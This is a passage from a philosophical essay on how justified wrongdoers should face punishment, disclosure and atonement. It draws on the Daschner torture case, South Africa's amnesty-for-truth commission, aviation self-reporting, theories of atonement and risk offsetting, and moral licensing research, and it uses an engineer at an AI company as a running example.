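Removal from office is not always clearly a punishment. Voters might remove a minister who ordered torture because he disgusts them, or because they think that he did well but that nobody who has ordered torture should keep power over prisoners. Only the first is clearly a punishment, although he loses his salary either way. De Wijze includes removal from office among the possible sanctions, along with criminal trials, electoral defeat, social ostracism and, as a form of self-punishment, resignation. He would require any penalty to be proportionate and not cruel, and would allow more discretion than with ordinary offenders.

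Accepting punishment also differs from deserving it. Even if Levy is right that a justified politician deserves no sentence, the politician cannot be the sole judge of whether he was justified. He may have misjudged the evidence or wanted to look decisive. He therefore has good reason to report what he did, stand trial and comply with the verdict, much as the protester goes quietly to jail. His duty is to let others judge him, and he would fulfil it even if they acquitted him.

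### The warning to Wolfgang Daschner

The Frankfurt case tests these distinctions because Daschner did report what he had done. According to WSWS (2004), a socialist news site very critical of him, he put a memorandum in the police files and called for a police martial arts expert because he was prepared to carry out the threat. Eggert dates the order to September 2002, but *Police Chief Faces Fine in 'Torture' Case* (2004), a Deutsche Welle report, puts the interrogation in October. The threat worked on the kidnapper, Magnus Gäfgen, but the boy, Jakob von Metzler, was already dead.

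Prosecutors asked the court for a suspended fine of €27,000 and a €10,000 payment to charity. On 20 December 2004 the judges found Daschner guilty and gave him a suspended fine of €10,800, which he would have to pay only if he came before the court again within a year. DW's *Police Chief Fined in Torture Case* (2004) reports that the judges acknowledged he had hoped to save the child. WSWS's *Germany* (2005) gives the usual sentence for aggravated coercion as between six months and five years. The law article *Völkerrechtliche Implikationen des Falls Daschner* explains that the court used a provision for admonishing offenders because of his motive. German law does not count an admonishment as a penalty, and it left him without a previous conviction.

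The court thus declared that Daschner had committed a crime but made him pay nothing. Levy could welcome much of this, since the judges confronted the events without punishing anyone severely, but Walzer could hardly call the outcome a determinate penalty. For de Wijze's second justification, the issue is whether the verdict sufficiently recognized what the police had done to Gäfgen. The judges of the European Court of Human Rights disagreed about this in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). The majority described the fines as token and found Germany's redress inadequate as a whole, as the human rights organization REDRESS reports in *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)*. In an opinion reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, six judges dissented in part and asked what purpose the ruling served when German courts had already acknowledged "expressly and unequivocally" that the police had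 treated Gäfgen inhumanly.

The majority has the stronger argument if victims can believe recognition only when it involves some sacrifice. But as Ast explains in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights*, the court held that the ban on torture has no exceptions, even when another person's life is at risk. Legally, Daschner had a mitigating motive but no justification, so the judges were not deciding how to treat someone who had acted rightly. Someone who thinks Daschner was justified can use the court's reasoning as a guide to what victims need, but not as evidence that people with dirty hands deserve punishment.

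Daschner also lost his post, though Gäfgen argued that his later post amounted to a promotion. Deciding liability took longest. Gäfgen applied in 2005 for legal aid to sue for the trauma of the threat, and German courts turned him down until the Federal Constitutional Court overruled them in 2008. According to the case summary on Lexploria, the matter was still before a lower court when the Strasbourg judges ruled. De Wijze asks how, under Levy's proposal, society is supposed to compensate a terrorist it has tortured, and few taxpayers would be happy to compensate a man who had murdered a child. But Levy's view implies that they should, because the murder did not entitle the police to threaten him with torture.

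By the arithmetic above, a penalty with a weight of 20 would have stopped Daschner, who could hope to save at most one life, but a suspended fine would not have. Whether that counts for or against the fine depends on whether he should have made the threat, which the example cannot settle.

### Gross's proposal to let the public decide

Steven Lukes (2005), in *Liberal Democratic Torture*, asks how the law should treat an official who resorts to torture to avert some terrible harm. The legal scholar Oren Gross had proposed, in his essay "The Prohibition on Torture and the Limits of the Law", that the legal ban should remain absolute, even in emergencies. Under his proposal, an official who believes that only torture can prevent a catastrophe may decide to break the law, but she must do so openly and admit what she did. The public then decides whether to ratify her act or punish her. Prosecutors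 can decline to charge her, a jury can acquit her, the head of state can pardon her, or voters can re-elect her, but she can't know in advance whether any of them will.

This provides some of the authority that Walzer could not find. It also handles deterrence better than a fixed penalty does. Suppose the public punishes 1 in 10 officials whose acts were justified and 9 in 10 who were reckless. If the penalty is 20, the expected penalty is 2 for a justified official and 18 for a reckless one. The official who expects to save 1.8 lives now acts, because the benefit of 18 exceeds the expected penalty of 2. The official who expects to save 0.3 lives does not, because the benefit of 3 is less than the expected penalty of 18.

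The calculation assumes that the public judges well, which it may not. People may judge by results, and so be harsh to an official whose reasonable attempt failed because the child was already dead. They may also forgive anything she does to someone they hate. Voters were unlikely to sympathize with Gäfgen, and they might not sympathize with a victim from an unpopular minority either. An independent court should probably decide first whether the official wronged someone and what that person should receive, leaving the public to decide only what happens to the official.

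Gross's proposal also differs from Walzer's on punishment. Walzer would honour the justified official for the good she did and punish her for the bad, while Gross would let the public spare her punishment altogether. She must still admit that she broke the law, and she must put herself at the public's mercy. If the arguments against punishing justified acts are sound, this is about as much as anyone can demand of her in the way of punishment. Her victim still has a claim to an apology and compensation.

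The proposal depends on the official coming forward, but she may do better by keeping quiet. Suppose she has a 1 in 10 chance of being found out if she hides the act, and would then face a penalty of 60 for the act and the concealment together. Her expected penalty for hiding it is 6. An official with a strong justification expects to lose only 2 by confessing, so she confesses. But an official with a doubtful case, who thinks the public is as likely to punish her as not, expects to lose 10 by confessing and has a reason to hide the act. The people whose acts most need examining are therefore the least likely to report them, unless the state reduces the expected penalty for confessing, for instance by offering an amnesty to those who disclose everything.

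## Truth commissions and amnesty in exchange for disclosure

An official with a doubtful case may confess if the state promises not to punish her. A public account of what she did then has to serve the purpose that Walzer wanted punishment to serve. South Africa tried this kind of exchange after apartheid, its system of white minority rule, ended in 1994. It offered conditional amnesty, which is freedom from legal liability in return for the truth about political crimes.

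The South African government's *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act* (1995) created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission and set the terms for amnesty. One of the Commission's three committees investigated what had happened to victims, another proposed reparations, and the third, the Amnesty Committee, decided who would receive amnesty.

### What an applicant had to do

Suppose a security policeman shot an opponent of apartheid in 1985. He had to apply for amnesty in his own name, because organizations could not apply. The crime had to fall between 1 March 1960 and a cut-off eventually set at 10 May 1994, the day Nelson Mandela became president. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*, he had to apply for each offence he had committed. On the form he described the act and its victims, and stated whether he had gained from it and whether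 he had acted on orders.

The applicant then had to show that the killing had a political objective. The Act covered state employees who acted within their duties, or reasonably believed they did, and members and supporters of political organizations and liberation movements. The Committee considered his motive, the circumstances, the gravity of the act, its target, any orders he had, and whether the act was proportionate to its aim. He could not get amnesty if he had killed for personal gain or out of spite. But he did not have to show that his aim was good, so both policemen who killed to preserve apartheid and guerrillas who killed to end it could qualify.

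His account also had to be complete. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Report of the Amnesty Committee* explains that he had to describe what he and everyone else involved did to plan and carry out the killing, and anything he did afterwards to hide it. If he lied about something important, the Committee refused amnesty. Because killing counted as a gross violation of human rights, he had to testify under oath at a public hearing, often in front of television cameras. His victim's relatives could then testify or make a statement, and the Committee could let them or their lawyers cross-examine him.

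The Committee had to grant amnesty to any applicant who met the conditions, and remorse was not one of them. Some applicants expressed deep remorse, some took pride in what they had done, and others said they would probably do the same again. Not requiring remorse avoids the puzzle about apology, since a man who still thinks he was right to kill can describe the killing honestly. The Commission argued that applicants effectively acknowledged their guilt by declaring an offence. But a man can admit that he broke the law without admitting that he did wrong, so the victim's relatives might learn every fact and still not hear him say that the killing was wrong.

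Amnesty ended all criminal and civil liability for the act. If the policeman was in prison, he went free and the state erased his conviction. His victim's family could no longer sue him or the state that had employed him, though a civil judgment they had already won still stood. The Committee published his name and his crime in the official gazette. If the Committee refused him amnesty, prosecutors could try him, but they could not use what he had told it or any evidence they found as a result.

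Innocent people could not get amnesty, because an applicant had to have committed an offence or a civil wrong. Members of township self-defence units ran into difficulty when they wrote on their forms that they had acted in self-defence, which is not a crime. Some prisoners said they had been wrongly convicted, and in some cases their fellow applicants agreed. Those who admitted their guilt went free, while those who denied it stayed in prison, and the Committee could only refer their cases to the government. The Committee called this a patent injustice. The requirement also gave innocent prisoners a reason to invent convincing confessions.

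### Seven thousand applications

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission received more than 7,000 amnesty applications concerning more than 14,000 incidents. The official tally in its *Amnesty Hearings & Decisions* shows that by 1 November 2000 the Amnesty Committee had granted 849 of 7,112 applications and refused 5,392, while applicants had withdrawn 248. The rest were duplicates, mixed decisions or unfinished cases. *Truth Commission*, a summary by the United States Institute of Peace, gives the same numbers of grants and refusals without a date, but the Committee worked until May 2001, so the final number of grants was higher.

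Only about 12 per cent of applications had succeeded by that date. About 65 per cent of applications came from people in custody, many of whom had committed ordinary crimes with no political aim, and the Committee disposed of 5,489 applications without a hearing. The refusals therefore show mainly that the political test excluded many people. They are weak evidence of how often applicants failed the test of full disclosure.

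The Committee was slow to insist on disclosure from the powerful. In November 1997 it granted amnesty, without hearing evidence, to thirty-seven members of the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that now governed the country. They had accepted responsibility for everything members did to carry out ANC policies, but had named no particular acts. The Commission went to court to set aside its own Committee's decision. In March 1999 the Committee refused amnesty to twenty-seven senior ANC members, including Deputy President Thabo Mbeki. Human Rights Watch (1999) applauded the refusal, arguing that the ANC could not expect amnesty for members who did not take individual responsibility.

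That seems right, although the leaders may have been more sincere than the engineer who took "full responsibility" in her second statement. A widow who hears that the ANC's leadership accepts responsibility for everything still does not know who planted the bomb. The Committee later stressed that it had not found the leaders guilty of anything. They had disclosed no offence for it to forgive.

### The families who wanted a trial

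Some victims' relatives opposed this exchange. The Azanian Peoples Organisation, a political party, and relatives of well-known victims went to court to challenge the section of the Act that removed criminal and civil liability. The relatives included the widow of Steve Biko, who died in detention in 1977, and the brother of Griffiths Mxenge, whom a police hit squad killed in 1981.

In *Azanian Peoples Organization (AZAPO) and Others v President of the Republic* (1996), the Constitutional Court of South Africa unanimously upheld the section. The interim constitution, which the parties had negotiated before the 1994 election, already stated that "amnesty shall be granted" for political offences. Judge Mahomed, who wrote the main judgment, called granting amnesty "a difficult, sensitive, perhaps even agonising, balancing act". He weighed justice for victims and their need for reparation against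 reconciliation, a quick transition to a new society, and the need to encourage wrongdoers to help uncover the truth.

This settled the legal question, but the families also had a moral complaint. They gave up a trial and a claim for damages, and most of the benefit went to other people, who got a peaceful transition and a fuller history of their country. Their position resembles the farmer's, except that they lost far more.

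The Commission's first reply was that large-scale trials were never possible, because the old government's forces were still too strong when the parties made their agreement. If so, the families lost less than it seems. But a single lawsuit would have been enough for Biko's widow, and the amnesty could bar it.

The second reply was that acknowledgment is a form of justice. The Commission granted that for many people justice means punishment in proportion to the crime, and that some victims felt amnesty failed to respect their suffering. But it denied that accountability requires punishment. The hearings publicly identified the perpetrators and explained, where possible, how the crimes had come about.

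Acknowledging a crime can give people some of what they want from punishment. A family may learn more from a man who has to tell everything than from a defendant whose lawyer advises him to keep quiet. Many amnesty applicants also found public exposure humiliating, which might help a victim's relatives believe that the killer had faced what he did. But a hearing could be as unpleasant for a man who had killed one person as for a man who had killed twelve, and some applicants seem to have found it no burden. If murderers deserve to suffer in proportion to their crimes, the hearings did not give them what they deserved.

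That last objection does not apply to everyone with a moral remainder. If Levy is right that justified agents deserve no punishment, a politician who rightly ordered a terrible act doesn't escape anything he deserves by giving a full public account. So acknowledgment is a better substitute for punishment for him than for a policeman who murdered to preserve apartheid. South Africa relied on acknowledgment for both kinds of people, and its Committee did not have to decide whether an applicant's act had been justified.

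The state also owed the families something, by the reasoning behind the compensation thesis, because it had overridden their right to sue for the sake of the whole country. The Act partly recognized this claim by requiring the Amnesty Committee to refer the victims it identified to the committee on reparations. But that committee could only make recommendations, so the policeman's victim's family had to wait for Parliament to decide on reparations, while he went free at once. The Amnesty Committee found it understandable that people called its work "perpetrator friendly", but denied that it had been insensitive to victims.

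According to the Committee, some victims who attended the hearings opposed amnesty to the end, some were frustrated because they thought the applicant was still hiding something, and some embraced and forgave him. Often they said only that they now knew how and why the killing had happened. This suggests that disclosure mattered even to people who did not forgive. But the Committee was describing its own hearings, and the people who came were not a random sample of victims, so its account doesn't show how many victims would have preferred a trial.

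### When an offer of amnesty gets the truth

The policeman's reasons for applying can be put in numbers. Suppose he committed two murders. A conviction for either would have a weight of 60 for him, and having to describe either in public has a weight of 4. If *p* is the chance that a court will otherwise convict him of a murder, he does better to disclose it when

60*p* > 4, or *p* > 1/15.

A witness saw the first murder, so he puts the chance of conviction at 1 in 2. Keeping quiet about it carries an expected loss of 30, so he applies for amnesty. Nobody has connected him with the second murder, and he puts the chance of conviction at 1 in 20. Keeping quiet about that one carries an expected loss of only 3, so he does not mention it.

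Trading amnesty for disclosure requires a credible threat of prosecution. The first agents of the apartheid state to apply for amnesty were five members of a Security Branch unit who, according to the Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business. Tutu truth and reconciliation*, "rushed to apply" to escape prosecution. Thirty members of the unit eventually applied, for crimes that included 45 murders. Only thirty-one people applied from the entire South African Defence Force. Soldiers may have feared prosecution less than these policemen did, though the difference could also have other causes, such as loyalty or the kinds of operations the two forces carried out.

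The need for a threat also weakens the Commission's first reply to the families. If trials were out of the question, the policeman had no legal reason to confess. The amnesty could work only if some trials were likely enough to frighten him, and in that case some families did lose a trial they might have had. The threat must also continue after the offer ends, because someone who expects a pardon later has less reason to tell the truth now. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch's *Truth and Justice* (2003) discusses the South African president's 2002 pardon of 33 prisoners, some of whom had earlier failed to get amnesty.

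A threat alone did not make the policeman mention his second murder. The Committee interpreted "full disclosure" to require all the relevant facts about the incident in the application, but nothing about other incidents. Critics objected that this let applicants withhold whatever was unlikely to be discovered. The Committee maintained that it had read the Act correctly, but accepted that the criticism was "serious and substantial".

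A stricter test would have cancelled the policeman's amnesty for the first murder if he hid the second and it came out. Hiding it would then risk punishment for both murders, an expected loss of 120*p*. At a 1 in 20 chance of conviction this is 6, which is more than the loss of 4 from shame, so he discloses both. If he thought the chance was 1 in 100, the expected loss would be only 1.2, and he would still hide the second murder. The rule might also be harsh on an applicant who had honestly forgotten something from 1975, and it would need an exception for him.

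Amnesty in exchange for disclosure also requires a body that can check what people say. In April 1997 the Amnesty Committee had thirteen staff members for thousands of applications. The staff later grew to ninety-four, but the Committee still had too few investigators, and it held some hearings before anyone had fully corroborated the applicant's story. Government departments had destroyed many old files. Applicants often claimed that they had lied at their original trials, so the Committee had to decide whether the new story was truer than the old one.

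Victims and other interested parties could help check the disclosures. In one case, people asked the High Court to overturn the amnesties two men, Williamson and Raven, had received for sending bombs, arguing that they had not told the truth about how they identified their targets and built one of the devices. The Court had not decided the case when the Committee reported. But many victims' families could not question an account because they did not know it had been given and had no evidence of their own.

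### Pilots who report their mistakes

Aviation has a more modest exchange of this kind. In the United States, a pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. NASA, which has no power to punish her, removes her name and other identifying details before sharing the report with others so they can learn from the mistake.

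The FAA may still find out about the mistake from another source, such as radar. If she sent her report within ten days and meets certain other conditions, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, though it can still record that she broke a rule. The protection covers only inadvertent mistakes. It does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence to fly, and a pilot cannot use it if the FAA has found her in violation within the past five years.

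In South Africa the public learned the policeman's name because his victim's family wanted to know who had killed their relative. A passenger who lands safely after a pilot's mistake has no comparable interest in the pilot's name. She mainly needs other pilots to avoid the same mistake, which they can do without knowing who made it. If the plane crashes, her family will want to know who was responsible, and the pilot's anonymity is no longer protected.

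The two arrangements also forgive nearly opposite things. South Africa could forgive deliberate murder if it was political and the killer disclosed everything, but not murder from greed or spite. The FAA waives penalties for honest mistakes, but can still punish deliberate violations even if the pilot reports them candidly. The FAA also keeps the violation on the pilot's record, whereas South Africa erased the policeman's conviction.

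The same three conditions matter to the pilot. She has a reason to report because the FAA may catch her on radar anyway. The exclusions are a limited test of whether her report deserves protection. Checking is less important than it was in South Africa, because a false report about an altitude is less harmful than a false story about a murder, and many reports of the same problem can support one another.

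An arrangement like this could protect the engineer at the AI company if she had accidentally skipped a safety test. It would protect her much less for helping to train a model she considers dangerous, because that choice is deliberate. In this she is more like the applicants in South Africa, though her work may be justified and many of their crimes were not.

### Amnesty while the danger continues

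South Africa's amnesty applied to a conflict that was supposed to be over. The state first set the cut-off date for crimes it would cover at 5 December 1993, partly to deter people from using violence to disrupt the coming election. Some white right-wing groups and black guerrillas went on fighting. After many of them agreed to take part in the democratic process, the state moved the date to May 1994 so they could apply. The Commission thought this would help national unity, and it may have been right. But it also meant that people who ignored the first deadline could get amnesty for crimes they committed after it.

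The engineer's project has no cut-off date, because her work is still going on. If the state promised her amnesty for any risk she later disclosed, it would in effect permit her to take reckless risks as long as she reported them afterward. The FAA reduces this problem by refusing to protect deliberate violations and by denying the waiver to pilots with a recent violation on record.

A better amnesty offer would cover what a worker has already done, but not what she does next. Suppose she kept quiet last month about a fault that made the model more dangerous. The state could waive her penalty for the delay if she reports the fault now, names everyone who knew about it, and helps an inspector confirm it. The waiver would not cover any fault she hides later, or continued work on the model after she learns that it is too dangerous to justify. Whistleblower law separately addresses protection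 against being fired for reporting.

The inspector would also have less to start from than the Amnesty Committee, which could begin with a dead man, a police file or a relative who remembered the day of the arrest. If the engineer hides a fault and no accident has happened, there may be no victim to question her and no outside sign that anything is missing. The inspector would have to examine the company's own tests and records while the work was going on. The effort is worthwhile because finding a fault in her model might still prevent the catastrophe, whereas the truth about a murder in 1985 comes too late to save the victim.

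## Making amends through later work

If the engineer reports a fault in time, she both informs and protects people. She could go further and spend years making projects like hers less dangerous. People who do such work sometimes think of it as atonement. Whether it can settle what they owe depends on what atonement requires and whom the work helps.

### Swinburne's four parts

Although "atonement" is a religious word, people without any religion also try to put right the wrongs they do to each other. The philosopher Richard Swinburne begins with such ordinary wrongs to explain how Christ could atone for human sins. In *Responsibility, Atonement, and Forgiveness* (2013), he imagines a thief who steals someone's watch. The thief must make reparation by returning the watch and compensating its owner for her trouble and distress. Reparation deals with the effects of the theft but not with his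 willingness to hurt her, so he must also repent, which means turning against what he did, and express his repentance in an apology. If the wrong was serious, an apology is often not enough, and he does penance by giving her something beyond what he owes, such as a small gift or an extra service.

Not every wrong requires all four parts. Swinburne separates subjective guilt, which comes from doing what one believes is wrong, from objective guilt, which comes from failing in an obligation, knowingly or not. A man who mistakenly thinks he has repaid a loan still has to repay it, but he can't repent of something he isn't to blame for.

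The driver who broke the farmer's fence is an awkward case because, unlike the borrower, she knew what she was doing and, unlike the thief, she thought it was right. But Swinburne excuses the borrower from repentance because he is blameless, and so is she. That leaves reparation and apology. Swinburne thinks forgiveness always requires some apology, but both apology and penance are puzzling from someone who would do the same again. The thief's gift shows that he wishes he had not stolen the watch, whereas the driver doesn't wish she had left the cyclist by the road. She could still spend a Saturday helping with the harvest, to show the farmer that she doesn't think she may break his fence whenever she can afford a new one.

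Swinburne also holds that other people can help someone atone but cannot do it for him. Suppose a man takes money to clean a house, spends it, and then has an accident that leaves him unable to clean. He should apologize and try to find another cleaner. Even if the house is not very dirty, the owner may want him to take part in getting it cleaned. Similarly, if the cyclist offers to pay for the fence, the driver should still go to the farmer herself.

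### Radzik on repairing a relationship

The philosopher Linda Radzik gives a secular account of atonement in her book *Making Amends* (2009). According to Calhoun's review of the book, Radzik rejects two simpler theories. One treats atonement as punishing oneself. Radzik answers that remorse matters because of the beliefs and attitudes it involves, not because it hurts, and that an apology can condemn the act just as well as self-punishment can. The other theory treats atonement as repaying a debt. If that were all, it wouldn't matter who paid, and some losses, such as a friend's trust, can't be repaid by anyone.

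Radzik thinks that someone who wrongs another person treats her as if she were worth less, and so damages their relationship. The victim has reason to resent him and expect worse, and others have reason to distrust him too. To atone, he must become trustworthy, withdraw the insult and repair the harm. Doing all this gives his victim and their community good reason to stop treating him as a wrongdoer, which Radzik calls moral reconciliation.

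The driver has to repair the fence, but she hasn't obviously insulted the farmer, since she would have driven through her own fence just as readily. She would insult him if she never came back. She has no fault to correct, but the farmer can't know that until he hears her reasons. On Radzik's account, a justified person mainly has to give others evidence that they can still trust her.

Counter-work can be part of this evidence, and Radzik leaves room for service to people other than the victim. The engineer's neighbours may wonder whether she would notice if her project became too dangerous to justify, or whether she just likes her job. If she gives up her evenings to make such projects safer, they have some reason to believe she takes the danger seriously, but still little reason to think she judges it correctly.

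Radzik argues that victims usually have a duty to reconcile with someone who has fully atoned. Calhoun objects that this duty is too demanding. A woman whose friend has betrayed her confidence need not tell that friend any more secrets, however well the friend has atoned, and one way for the friend to atone is to stop asking for them. The engineer could similarly help outsiders check her estimate of the risk, instead of asking people to trust it because she volunteers.

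### Debts to victims and help for strangers

Suppose the driver never pays the farmer the $300 he needs for a new fence, but gives $300 to a charity that mends fences after floods. Her donation does some good, but it doesn't fix the farmer's fence.

What someone owes a victim is less obvious when strangers need help more. In *Should Institutions Prioritize Rectification over Aid?*, a paper in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Thomas Douglas imagines someone who has wrongfully done minor damage to a billionaire's yacht when he notices a child drowning in the marina. He should save the child before paying the owner, or even instead of paying if he can't do both. But when the needs are similar, many people think the victim comes first. In another of Douglas's cases, Anne cycles recklessly and knocks down Ben, while a gust of wind knocks down Claire nearby. Their injuries are about equally bad,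 and Anne can help only one of them. It seems she should help Ben.

It is surprisingly hard to explain why Anne should help Ben rather than Claire. Helping Claire need not show indifference to Ben, because Anne could apologize to him profusely first. The need to deter reckless cyclists doesn't explain it either, because a rule that Anne must help either her victim or someone equally badly hurt would deter her just as well, as long as both kinds of help were equally burdensome. Perhaps helping Ben would cancel what she did, so that on balance she would have done nothing to anyone. Douglas thinks this may be true of a thief who returns what he stole, but doubts it is true of someone who can only treat an injury. The explanation he finds most promising comes from the legal theorists Tony Honoré and Stephen Perry, who argue that people could not see themselves as agents at all unless the outcomes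 of their actions belonged to them. This would distinguish Ben's injury, which Anne caused, from Claire's.

Douglas is unsure whether victims really should come first, and he discusses only wrongful harm. But even if they should not, the yacht case shows only that helping a stranger may come first, not that it cancels the debt to the victim. The billionaire can still demand compensation once the child is safe. If saving a child cancelled the debt, someone who had already saved a child could scrape a yacht and owe its owner nothing.

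A person can discharge a debt by helping strangers if the victim agrees. The farmer might tell the driver to send the $300 she owes him to the air ambulance. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson report another possibility, from the philosopher Victor Tadros, that wrongdoers can sometimes exchange their duties. If the driver had broken a fence on holiday in Scotland, and a Scottish tourist had broken one near the driver's home, each could discharge their duty by mending the fence nearer home, but only because both farmers would get their fences repaired.

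### Repairing, offsetting and balancing

Repairing a harm means doing something about it for the person who suffered it. Offsetting a risk means removing as much risk as one adds. Balancing one's record means doing enough good, for anyone, to make up for the bad one has done.

John and colleagues use "offsetting" for preventing a harm, repairing it, and doing good elsewhere, but one of their examples shows how much these differ. Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he repairs some of the harm. If he donates to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, or to UNICEF, Gemma gets nothing. This last approach looks much worse when the wrong is grave. In another of their examples, Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside because he enjoys arson, then pays for fire safety abroad,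 which prevents at least as many deaths. Nobody would say that this makes the arson permissible.

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2022) ask when a person can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with one that reduces risk. They think it depends on each person's prospect, meaning the harms that might happen to her and how likely each one is. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, a reply to a critic, they compare Meg and Greg, whose motorboats leak a toxin into a river that people drink from downstream. Both own machines that extract the toxin, but Meg runs hers in the river where she boats, while Greg runs his in a different river.

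Suppose 1,000 people live on each river, and each already has a 1 per cent chance of dying from the toxin. A boat trip raises the risk for everyone on that river by 0.1 percentage points, which amounts to one expected death, and an extractor lowers it by the same amount.

| | Risk to each person on the first river | Risk to each person on the second river | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes boating | 1.0% | 1.0% | 20 |
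| Meg boats and extracts on the first river | 1.0% | 1.0% | 20 |
| Greg boats on the first river and extracts on the second | 1.1% | 0.9% | 20 |

The total is the same in every row. But Greg has made everyone on the first river more likely to die and has given them nothing in return. He cannot answer their complaint by pointing to people he has helped on another river. If he ran his extractor for twice as long, the risk on the second river would fall to 0.8 per cent and the expected deaths to 19. Someone who cared only about the total would then prefer Greg's trip to Meg's, but the people on the first river would have the same complaint as before.

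Meg may still change who dies, because she adds toxin in one place and removes it in another. Barry and Cullity compare this to a lottery that picks one person to suffer a harm. Shaking the bag before the draw will probably change who is picked, but it makes nobody more likely to be picked.

John and colleagues think that prospects cannot be all that matters. Their example is Carolina, a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians, then has second thoughts and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Even if the vest lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it, so that nobody's prospect is worse, she has clearly acted wrongly. Barry and Cullity can reply that they claimed only that offsetting removes the objection about imposing risk. Carolina fired in order to kill people, with no plan to protect them, whereas Meg switches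 on her extractor as she sets out.

Even Meg's kind of offsetting might seem wasteful if the same money could do more good elsewhere. Orri Stefánsson argues that people have stronger reasons to give to highly effective charities than to offset their carbon emissions. As Berkey reports in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, his main reason is that the offsets don't protect the people the emissions endanger. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) answers that offsets may still satisfy some of the duties we owe to particular people, which gives us a stronger reason to buy them than to donate. Barry and Cullity add that someone who could remove a serious risk can't usually justify leaving it in place by saying she spent the money helping others. This seems right about Meg. If she left her extractor off and sent the money to a hospital abroad, she would be treating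 the people downstream much as Greg does.

### What the engineer can count as an offset

Barry and Cullity do not count every reduction in risk as an offset. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey describes their case of a man whom the people downstream have already paid to run his extractor. He cannot also use that work to offset his boat trip, because he already owed it to them. By the same reasoning, the engineer can't offset her part in the project by finding faults during working hours, because her employer pays her to find them.

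Barry and Cullity also give no credit for stopping other people from imposing risks. Suppose a man pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip and then takes the same trip himself. The river is no dirtier than if he had stayed at home and let Ned go. They still think he acts wrongly, because he has only replaced Ned's pollution with his own. This is a problem for the engineer, who stays partly because her replacement would be more dangerous.

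Berkey agrees about this case but thinks the rule is too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and Ned and the man each plan a trip that would add 100 more. The man can extract 100 units for $100, or pay Ned $50 to stay home. If he spends all $100 on extraction, the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 on extracting 50 units, it ends up with 1,050. Barry and Cullity's view permits the first plan and forbids the second, although the second costs the same and leaves everyone downstream safer. Berkey proposes instead that the man must spend at least what full extraction would cost, in whatever way reduces the risk most. He may not profit from Ned's bad intentions by making his own trip cheaper.

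Berkey thinks nobody may go boating for fun if no extractor exists. The engineer is in a similar position because she has no known way to remove a 2 in 100 chance of catastrophe, so she cannot justify her job by promising to offset its risk. If she has a justification, it must come from protecting people. Berkey allows that someone else's wrongful plans can justify acting to protect people, as when a bystander injures an attacker to save his victim. The engineer is partly protecting others, but she resembles the boater, who serves only his own enjoyment, to the extent that she stays for her salary.

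Timing also limits what the engineer can offset. Barry and Cullity consider someone who offsets her carbon emissions about a year late throughout her life. They start from an estimate that a lifetime of emissions shortens other people's lives by about six months in total. Since the gases stay in the air for more than 1,000 years, offsetting them a year late leaves only about four hours of that loss. But if the engineer's project could end in catastrophe next spring, the safety work she plans for her retirement will not protect anyone from it.

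Joseph Rotblat's counter-work was valuable even though it repaired none of the harm done in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to which his earlier work had contributed. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left late in 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up. He later worked on the medical uses of physics, and in 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to control nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. No one can calculate whether Pugwash removed as much danger as Rotblat had added. But anything that made nuclear war less likely protected almost everyone the bomb endangered, including the survivors in Japan, so he was more like Meg than like Greg. He had also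 stopped working on the bomb before he began his counter-work.

### A licence to do harm

People who expect to make amends later may feel free to do harm now. John and colleagues mention the indulgences that the Catholic Church once gave in return for donations, and a parody website where people who had cheated on a partner could pay someone else to stay faithful.

They also argue that nobody can make a wrong act permissible by helping strangers. If a person could do this for a small wrong, it would be arbitrary to deny that she could do it for a slightly worse one by helping a little more. Repeated often enough, this reasoning implies that Marvin may burn down the house if he gives enough to fire safety. One might reply that reasoning by small steps is unreliable, since a similar argument would prove that no number of grains makes a heap. Still, a defender of balancing should say roughly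 how serious a wrong must be before balancing fails, and that is hard to do.

Someone with a moral remainder can avoid this argument, because her permission to act never depended on the good she would later do for strangers. But the prospect of making amends could still affect her judgment. An engineer who plans to do ten years of safety work may examine her reasons for staying less carefully than one who plans no such work.

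Psychologists have studied something close to this, called "moral licensing", in which people who have behaved well then behave worse. In a 2001 study by Monin and Miller, participants who had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were afterwards more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision. The effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later replication across many laboratories found an effect of only 0.15. The paper combined 217 results from studies with 31,242 participants and found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, where the effect was 0.25.

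*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), the most informative recent analysis, covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The researchers predicted in advance that licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, would be stronger when other people were watching. The effect was 0.65 when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not. Journals prefer to publish positive results, so the researchers corrected for studies that were probably missing, which reduced the effect to 0.51 for observed participants and to -0.01, practically nothing, for the others. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.51 means that the average person who has just done something good behaves worse than about 70 per cent of people who have not.

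These experiments don't test the objection directly, because the good deed comes first in all of them, while the objection is about people who do harm now because they intend to do good later. Ferguson and colleagues also found that people who had behaved badly tended to do more good afterwards, with an effect of 0.27, but this doesn't show that they behaved badly because they expected to make up for it. An imaginary hiring decision in a laboratory is also very different from years of work on a dangerous machine.

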